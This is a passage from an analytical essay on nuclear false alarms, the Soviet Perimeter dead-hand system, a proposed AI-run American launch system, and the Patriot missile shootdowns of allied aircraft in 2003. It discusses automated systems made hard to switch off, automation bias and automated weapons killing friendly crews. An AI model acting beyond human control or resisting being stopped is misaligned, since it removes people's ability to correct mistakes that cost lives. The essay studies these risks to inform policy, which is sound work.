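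Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into 2s, so the test messages looked like reports of an attack. NORAD's own displays received their data by a different route, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

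On June 6, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and succeeded. Engineers had added a program to catch the false data, but it failed. SAC's crews started their engines again, three days after a false alarm from the same source. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

SAC reacted as it did because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Brown explained that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the decision as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines doesn't commit them to an attack. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was transmitting. The command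 posts also opened a permanent voice line so a person could quickly contradict a false display.

GAO found NORAD's computers inadequate for its work, but NORAD planned to upgrade them and keep using them until a replacement was ready in 1988. A country can't switch off its only missile warning system for several years while it waits for a better one.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the same alarms, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Both views fit what happened. The officers judged well, but they also had working sensors whose readings contradicted the computer warnings, and nobody had to decide whether to fire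 a missile.

### Petrov and the Oko satellites, September 1983

In September 1983 the false data came from the sensors. The Soviet Union's Oko ("eye") satellites watched for launches from American missile fields. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), they had entered service in late 1982 before they were fully ready. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that ground radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30.

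Shortly after midnight on September 26, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that had to validate such warnings. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest." Operators using other equipment told him they had seen no missiles, but his instructions required him to rely on the computer. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, but he did not know he was right until 23 minutes later.

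Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. The best known is that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed nearly thirty levels of checks so easily. He knew the system unusually well because he had worked on its software. But in a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure that the alert was false, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50.

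Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle to reduce background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward it. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that it could always see the fields from two angles.

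Writers disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. According to the BBC, a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the political climate of the time, and Petrov believed that none of his superiors would have questioned his report. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical Russian article, says his report would have gone to the main warning center, which compared satellite data with data from other sensors before informing the leaders who could order a launch. The article quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that Oko was still in trial operation and was not connected to the system for controlling the nuclear forces.

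Lata's claim is hard to reconcile with an officer under orders to validate Oko's warnings. Forden and colleagues also infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff may have received the alert automatically, since its officers seem to have been calling him for information. But the skeptics are probably right that Petrov's word alone would not have been enough to trigger a launch. Podvig argues that early warning had a limited role in Soviet nuclear planning and was mainly meant to detect a massive attack. Some specialists on the Soviet forces go further and think the leadership would at most have raised the forces' readiness and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

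Ground radars could not see over the horizon, so they could have contradicted the satellites only when real missiles would have been about 15 minutes away. Soviet leaders who waited for radar evidence would probably have discovered the mistake, but they would have lost half of the half hour they had to respond, including all the time that Oko was supposed to add. Petrov's judgment saved them from having to choose whether to wait, but he had to depart from his instructions.

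### Why almost every alarm is false

Petrov guessed that the alarm was as likely to be real as false. A calculation from the American figures suggests that it was much more likely to be false than he thought.

Suppose that a country can expect one surprise nuclear attack per century, which is a pessimistic assumption, and that its sensors detect 99% of attacks. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, or about two a year, and none of them concerned a real attack. At that rate, a century would bring about 200 false alarms at this level and one real one. In general, if a is the expected number of attacks per year, d the share that the sensors detect, and f the number of false alarms per year, then

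P(attack | alarm) = da / (da + f).

With a = 0.01, d = 0.99 and f = 2, the probability is about 0.5%. The table's first row uses the senators' count of conferences in 1979 on detections that might have threatened North America. They counted another 1,544 routine conferences that year.

| Alarm | False alarms per year | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly threatening detection | 78 | 0.01% |
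| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 0.5% |
| Threat assessment conference, with ten times fewer false alarms | 0.2 | 5% |
| Threat assessment conference, confirmed by a second kind of sensor | 0.002 | 83% |
| Unconfirmed conference in a week with a 1% risk of attack | 2 | 20% |

Detecting 99% of attacks barely improves the odds that an alarm is real, because attacks are so rare. Even cutting false alarms tenfold would leave about twenty for every real one.

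Confirmation by a second sensor helps much more. The fourth row assumes that this sensor also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a thousand. Satellites and radars are a good pair because satellites detect heat and radars track objects, so clouds that trigger a false alarm from a satellite won't trigger one from a radar. But their data must reach the officers by separate routes, or a fault in a shared computer can corrupt both. The radar data also arrive 10 to 15 minutes after the satellite warning, and a leader who launches before then is acting on a chance of perhaps one in 200 that the attack is real.

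Even an 83% chance of attack may be too low to justify launching. At that probability, launching is the better choice only if losing the silo missiles would be more than about a fifth as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country that also has missile submarines hidden at sea loses much less by waiting, since it can retaliate later.

Defenders of launch on warning can reasonably reply that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. If so, the posture makes a real attack less likely. But that also makes any given alarm more likely to be false, so launching in response to one is most dangerous when the posture is most effective as a deterrent.

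An unconfirmed alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. In a week when the risk of attack is 1%, the same alarm has about a one in five chance of being real. Leaders would have good reason to take it more seriously than in an ordinary week, even though it would still probably be false. Officers also learn from experience to expect false alarms, and Brown worried that they might one day ignore a real one.

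### Who might launch on warning today

The United States still keeps its silo-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, so the president has the option of firing them before an attack lands. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the posture, argued that safeguards weakened after planners adopted this option in the late 1970s. Western analysts commonly credit Russia with a similar option, although Podvig's history is a reason to be cautious about how far Russia would rely on it. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe the country moving toward a similar posture, which it calls "early warning counterstrike," and building about 300 new silos. Britain and France have no silo-based missiles, so they have much less reason to launch quickly.

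Because a missile's flight time is fixed, AI can give the president more time only by shortening the time people now spend collecting and comparing data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to process satellite and radar data more efficiently than human analysts, who may struggle to keep up in a crisis. It could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks for the US Space Force. Agahi's main reservation is that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

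The old alarms suggest that such software would help in some cases but not others. A program that monitored equipment for faults might well have caught the faulty chip in 1980. The 1979 exercise data would have been harder to catch because engineers had designed them to resemble an attack, and a program that compared them with the expected pattern might have found a good match. Software trained on ordinary reflections could also have misread the unusual ones over Montana. In June 1980, the nonsense on the displays helped officers see that something was wrong, and they would have lost that clue if an AI had turned the data into one coherent summary.

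Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

If AI does save time, say ten minutes, planners could use it to wait for the radars, which on the figures above would be worth far more than a better satellite. They could also rely on the faster assessment and plan to launch sooner. The pressure to launch early will remain as long as leaders believe they cannot retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Soviet Union tried to remove that fear with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership.

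## Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and Russian generals have since said it still works. Strategists use the term "dead hand" for any system that can order retaliation when a country's leaders are dead or cut off from their missiles. They call an attack on the leaders decapitation.

The Soviet military had feared such a strike for years. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, draws on interviews with former Soviet officials conducted as the Cold War ended. One of them, Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry, said that the only possible targets for the Pershing II missiles the United States had deployed in Europe were the leaders in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of the Pershings' range.

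*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, describes Perimeter as a "fail deadly" mechanism, meaning that a loss of control or contact leads toward an attack. The dead-man's handle on a train is fail-safe, because the train stops if the driver lets go. Soviet missile forces also had fail-safe procedures. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that if enemy troops were about to overrun a missile silo, his men would have blown up the missile with mines rather than fire it.

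### From the switch to the command rockets

Perimeter is normally off, and a senior leader has to switch it on in a crisis. Once it is on, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitors Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to an officer in a protected bunker who normally has no such power.

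Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said that if the link still works, the system waits, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour. If there are no further signs of attack, it shuts down, since somebody who can order retaliation is presumably alive.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) explains that the officers in the bunker launch small command rockets, which fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining intercontinental missiles. Each rocket carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, so a launch order can reach the silos even if an attack has destroyed the cables and radio stations on the ground. Soviet engineers flew the rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and six of those flights were fully successful.

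### Does anyone have to press a button?

Popular accounts often compare Perimeter to the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which triggers itself and nobody can stop. The best evidence for that comparison is Korobushin's December 1992 interview, in which he said that light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would together trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button."

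Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him nine months later. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. According to the interview summary that Hines and colleagues published, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized."

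The two men may partly have been talking about different things. Rijmenants (2010), summarizing Kataev's interview, describes the dead hand as one of two triggers for the same command missiles. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, likewise distinguish a version that people activated by hand from one that sensors could set off. The command missiles could therefore have been in service without the automatic trigger. The conflict remains, though, because several of the officials interviewed said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger too, for use only in a crisis.

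I would give Surikov's account more weight on this point because he was describing the fate of his own design and had no obvious reason to invent its rejection. Korobushin was answering a question about an American plan that emphasized attacks on Soviet leaders and command posts, and he wanted to show that the plan would have been futile. His interview also survives only as a summary from notes. He may have meant that nobody in the leadership would need to push a button, which is also true of a system with a crew.

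Later researchers mostly describe Perimeter as relying on a human crew. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said in 1993 that many Russian missiles could be fired automatically, but by 2007 he was calling the system "semi-automatic." Yarynich said that authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. Podvig also says that a launch requires human action. The journalist David Hoffman, in his history *The Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets, although supporters of automation have quoted the book's phrase "ultrafast and automated." Perimeter therefore probably cannot launch without human action. It is much less certain how the sensors work, or whether anyone has ever switched the system on in a real crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also notes that some former officials say no dead hand ever became operational.

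The reasons for rejecting full automation are only partly known. Burr and Savranskaya report that Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets explored automatic systems but found them "too dangerous and unreliable." Danilevich also said that automatic systems had become unnecessary because early warning had improved and crews could launch missiles sooner. According to Hoffman, officials looked at the blueprint and thought it was crazy. Surikov did not explain Akhromeyev's decision.

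Whatever his reasons, Akhromeyev is the clearest example of a human check on this system that worked. He could overrule two officials who had approved the design, and he decided in peacetime, with no missile on its way.

### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose that a system launches whenever it loses contact with its leaders. Anyone who cuts the cable to disable it will start a war. Perimeter is safer than that because it also requires a sign of a nuclear explosion, and a leader has to have switched it on beforehand. In symbols, the crew receives launch authority only if

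on AND explosion detected AND no contact.

To illustrate how much the extra condition helps, suppose that in a month-long crisis there is a 1% chance of a long communications failure and a one in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report an explosion. If the two are independent, the chance of both, and so of the crew wrongly receiving authority, is one in 100,000. If somebody cuts the link for the whole month, that chance rises to one in 1,000, which makes a mistaken launch a hundred times more likely.

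The two failures may also share a cause. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, set off by accident or by terrorists, could activate the sensors and destroy the General Staff's communications even though no country had attacked. If the chance of that during the crisis is one in 10,000, it adds ten times as much risk as both faults occurring independently.

Losing contact also cuts the obvious route for an order to stand down, which I think matters even more for the question of stopping the system. The same link carries the evidence that the leaders are alive, so when it fails, the crew gains the authority to launch just as the leaders lose the means to stop them. If a stop order then arrived by some unusual route, the crew would suspect a forgery, since an enemy would have every reason to send one. The stop-order calculation shows how easily that suspicion can justify ignoring the order.

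Designers therefore have two reasons to protect a dead hand. The military reason is that an enemy who can disable it may risk a first strike. Korobushin said the silos for the command rockets could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet missile silos. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* connects Perimeter with a bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Parts of the bunker are believed to lie under about 1,000 feet of granite.

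The other reason is safety. If a broken cable can look the same as the loss of the government's leaders, engineers should install several cables and a few radio links. The extra links make it less likely that the system will lose contact with leaders who are still alive, and they help a stop order get through. More granite over the bunker protects the crew and the rockets but does neither of these things. It also makes the system harder for anyone outside to stop by force, including a Russian government that has lost contact with its officers.

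Designers also have to decide how the system should treat a sensor that stops reporting. If the lost signal counts as no evidence of an attack, an enemy can disable the dead hand by destroying the sensors first. But counting it as evidence means an ordinary power failure can bring the system closer to launching. Adding more sensors makes this problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

### Three officers with a checklist

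The crew is the last human check. According to Daily Kos (2009), three or four officers had a checklist. They had to confirm that the leadership had switched the system on, that they had lost all communication with their commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they had the power to launch.

Hoffman's wording suggests that the officers also had discretion, without which they would have added little to an automatic trigger except delay. But even officers who were free to refuse would have been in a worse position than Petrov, who could telephone headquarters and check with other operators. The crew of a dead hand acts only when it can't reach its commanders, who are the people best able to correct a mistake.

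A 2024 essay in War on the Rocks warns that having people in the loop is not enough. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without enough checking. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning unless something else confirmed it. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers about confirming evidence that had not existed. Three officers who have trained for years on a checklist might make the same mistake.

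The officers' one advantage would be time, because retaliation has no fixed deadline. As long as the bunker and some missiles survive, they could wait an hour for the link to come back. A dead hand with a strong bunker and a patient crew is safer than one whose crew expects to die within minutes, so in this case hardening the bunker may support human judgment.

### The case that Perimeter made war less likely

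Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. Without it, a leader who receives a warning of attack may have to launch immediately or risk dying before giving the order. With it, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, no warheads land and he switches it off. If it is real, somebody will retaliate even if he is dead.

A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let W be the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L the expected cost of waiting if the attack is real, which comes from the chance that the country never retaliates. Launching immediately is better only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds

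W / (W + L).

Suppose L and W are equal when a surprise attack has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation. The leader should then launch if the alarm is more than 50% likely to be real. If a dead hand cuts the chance of preventing retaliation to 10%, L falls to a ninth of its former value and the threshold rises to 90%. Early-warning systems have produced false alarms so often that an unconfirmed warning would almost never be 90% likely to be real.

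There is some evidence that Soviet leaders wanted this kind of alternative. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed both preemption (attacking an enemy who seems about to attack) and launch on warning. In the late 1960s political leaders pressed the military to make real retaliation possible, and improvements followed, including harder silos and command missiles. Podvig also points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on two kinds of sensors to confirm an attack. That gave it a stronger reason to build a command system that didn't depend on early warning.

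But a dead hand preserves only the order to retaliate. The command rockets are useless if the attack has also destroyed the missiles that should receive the order, so leaders with most of their missiles in silos would still feel some pressure to launch them before they were destroyed. Surikov said that truly knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles, launch equipment and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, and that they preferred preemption. If he was right, Perimeter had not achieved its purpose of removing the fear that an attack would prevent effective retaliation.

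Its secrecy also limited its value as a deterrent. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. Blair described Perimeter publicly eight years after it entered service. Secrecy doesn't affect Yarynich's argument, however, because the system could reassure a Soviet leader even if the Americans had never heard of it.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

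In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, propose a system that would act earlier than Perimeter. They argue that new weapons are leaving the president too little time. A Soviet ICBM left about half an hour, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning.

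Lowther and McGiffin first consider three responses other than automation, and find serious drawbacks in each. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, such as by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too would have very little time to react and might agree to arms control. The fourth option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and the AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

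They acknowledge that AI has often failed and that a system can't learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program learns the board game Go. They also say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country adopts.

The comparison with Perimeter is misleading in one important respect because, as Field points out, the American system wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would give up the condition that does most to protect Perimeter from false warnings, and also the main benefit Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, that it lets leaders wait. In effect it would be launch on warning with a machine making the final judgment. The president would also have to decide in advance about attacks that nobody had yet imagined.

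Michael Horowitz, who has long studied military automation, told Field that an algorithm for detecting a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. He also thought the United States had little need for the system, because it can accept some loss of warning time as long as it is confident that enough weapons will survive to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that the more confident a country is in its ability to retaliate, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces.

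Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on retaliation means accepting a first strike and the deaths of many Americans. That is true, but a faster counterattack would not stop warheads already in flight. It could save those lives only by deterring the attack, and submarines hidden at sea already provide much of that deterrence.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) also disputes the premise that new weapons give leaders less time. He argues that over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo, threatens coastal cities but can't reach an inland target such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He thinks Russia built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile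 defenses.

O'Brien's strongest objection is that the system could not rely on its data the way a Go program can rely on the positions of the pieces. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary will feed false information to the sensors, and even a conventional war may destroy the satellites and communications that supply the system. The system would then have to determine whether a missing data feed was caused by a fault, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. Perimeter has the same problem interpreting silence, but this system might respond before anything had exploded.

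The alternatives he lists are cheaper and more familiar. They include mobile command posts, refueling the president's plane in flight and giving submarine captains a letter of last resort. In Britain, the prime minister writes these letters, which contain instructions for the captain to open if the government has been destroyed. This is also a kind of dead hand, since the captain has to infer from silence that the government is gone. But if the enemy can't find the submarine, the captain can spend days checking before opening the letter.

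### Automated threats and the off switch

A dead hand like Perimeter is meant to deter a nuclear attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might use an automated system for coercion instead. They start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader's threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, and the adversary knows it. Similarly, handing the decision to a computer might make the threat easier to believe.

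They tested this on the British public and on members of parliament. Participants read that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other Russian AI will launch automatically when early-warning systems detect NATO's action. In both versions British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system is on.

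In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public were each assigned one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 people and milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions of the milder wording in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
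|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% without automation | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

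The public result on credibility is the most solid, since it appeared in both samples. The MPs' result is odder because they didn't think an automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs is only about ten people, so another sample could give quite a different figure. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings for a general audience as showing that automated threats were more credible and more effective, which oversimplifies the MPs' results.

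Automation also did not make most people give in. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of the public still supported defying Putin, depending on the scenario. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the figure was 54% when Putin had made only a vague threat. Much of the drop in support therefore came from the explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated.

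For the question of self-preservation, the important part is whether the launch can be cancelled. If Putin could cancel the automated launch at any time, NATO might send in one aircraft and wait for him to do so, and his threat would be little better than an ordinary one. A state that wants to coerce others in this way therefore has a motive to make the system hard to switch off, and to make sure its adversaries know that it is. This incentive belongs to the government rather than to the system.

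The experiments support this argument only indirectly, because none of them varied whether Putin could cancel the launch. The credibility result held in the second public study, which left open whether he could, so a state may gain some credibility without giving up the ability to cancel. Participants also had to accept that the system was on, which a real adversary might not believe. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the dead hand in an online post, President Trump announced that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

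Perimeter's defensive purpose creates no such motive. The system is supposed to act only when the leaders are dead or out of reach, so letting them switch it off while they are alive does not weaken the threat. A government that wanted only to survive a decapitation strike could keep a working off switch and say so publicly. Removing the switch, or boasting of having removed it, would probably mean that the government was planning to threaten somebody.

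Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders may be reluctant to give up personal control, and this reluctance may be the best protection against such a system. A leader might try to avoid the choice by announcing that nobody can stop the machine while secretly keeping a way to stop it. But the engineers and officers who maintained the secret switch would know about it, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to recruit them.

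## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two soldiers sit at the controls of each battery of Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that was not designed to be hard to stop. They can call off an engagement even after the interceptor has left the launcher. Yet in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three men aboard. A Patriot radar also locked on to a third aircraft, whose pilot fired at the radar.

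### How a battery tracks, classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat and displays a symbol on the screens of the two soldiers operating the system. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer recognizes hostile missiles partly by how they fly and partly by their failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers this radio signal with a code. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and the battalion works under Air Force control.

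Patriot has two modes, which differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where speed mattered far more than the occasional mistake. Patriot operates lower down, in air that may be full of friendly aircraft. Hawley mainly objects that its automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

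The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve every step. Crews switched to automatic mode, and after the war the Army had great confidence in the results. The evidence for that confidence was poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47 Scuds and later cut the number to 24. Joseph Cirincione, who directed a congressional study, thought the best evidence supported between zero and four.

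A Patriot battery also failed in the 1991 Gulf War because its crew had kept it running for too long. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes how a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had grown during continuous operation until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. A crew that expects an attack at any moment has a reason not to restart it.

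### Three incidents in eleven days

In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defense role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries. The table summarizes what is known about the three incidents.

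| Aircraft | How Patriot classified it | Mode | Human act | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 23 | Anti-radiation missile | Uncertain | Crew launched an interceptor | About a minute, or less than ten seconds; accounts differ |
| US Air Force F-16, March 24 | Unclear | Reportedly automatic | Pilot fired at the radar | Unclear |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2 | Ballistic missile | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Officer ordered launchers to ready | Seconds |

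### The Tornado and the battery's own defense

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and launched an interceptor, which killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

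The Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. Its encrypted IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

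The British report lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that Patriot fired without a crew. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace. The Cove's *Lessons Learned* points out that the second Tornado had working IFF, and that a crew who knew the two were flying together would have been more likely to override the computer's classification.

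The report says that the crew launched the missile but does not say which mode the system was in. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic, but that does not establish how much the soldiers had to do. The accounts also differ on timing. The British inquiry gave the crew about a minute to decide, while The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds, but he may have been measuring a shorter part of the engagement. The British figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and shared information with the Army's own investigators.

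US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense." Its investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The goal of protecting the battery probably helps explain the broad criteria, though not the failed IFF equipment or the missing code. Engineers who want a radar to survive every known anti-radiation missile will accept more false matches than engineers who are thinking only about Iraq. The crew also had permission to fire only because they were defending the battery, which had no authority to shoot at aircraft in general. If they had needed approval to defend themselves, they would have had to call through the neighboring battery, and the delay alone might have saved the Tornado. The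 British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Engineers wrote the criteria, commanders wrote the rules, and two soldiers believed a missile was about to hit them. None of this requires the machine to want anything. It is a mild case of self-protection built into the system, combined with ordinary human self-protection.

Some arithmetic helps to judge the rules. Let p be the chance that the object really is a missile, R the cost of letting it hit the radar, and F the cost of killing a friendly aircrew. Firing is better only if

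p > F / (F + R).

If the two outcomes would be equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. If losing the radar would be nine times as bad, because it would expose thousands of troops to chemical warheads, 10% is enough. The real chance was almost certainly far lower. Anti-radiation missiles are normally launched from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crew could not have known on the fourth night that this would continue, but the officers who wrote the rules could at least have compared the number of Iraqi and coalition flights so far. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an airplane, it needed much more restrictive rules.

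A crew can also defend against an anti-radiation missile by switching off the radar, so that the missile has no signal to follow. This may fail, because some missiles store the location of the signal's source. The battery also can't detect ballistic missiles while its radar is off. Protecting other people was therefore a reason to keep the radar on, even though this made the battery a target. Even an expendable, uncrewed battery would face this problem.

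### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, an anti-radiation missile fired by an American pilot did hit a Patriot radar. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

Coyle thought the pilot had probably mistaken the signal for an Iraqi one, and that he had done the right thing. Coyle expected investigators to look closely at Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar may lock on to a target without an operator's involvement. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the crew had left the radar and launcher on automatic while they sheltered from Iraqi mortar fire, which would have left nobody at the controls to stop a launch.

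The mortar fire in StrategyPage's account may be a garbled version of the explosion of the F-16's missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, said everyone thought they were under mortar attack when the missile hit, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. But there may also have been real mortar fire earlier, so it remains unclear whether anyone was at the controls.

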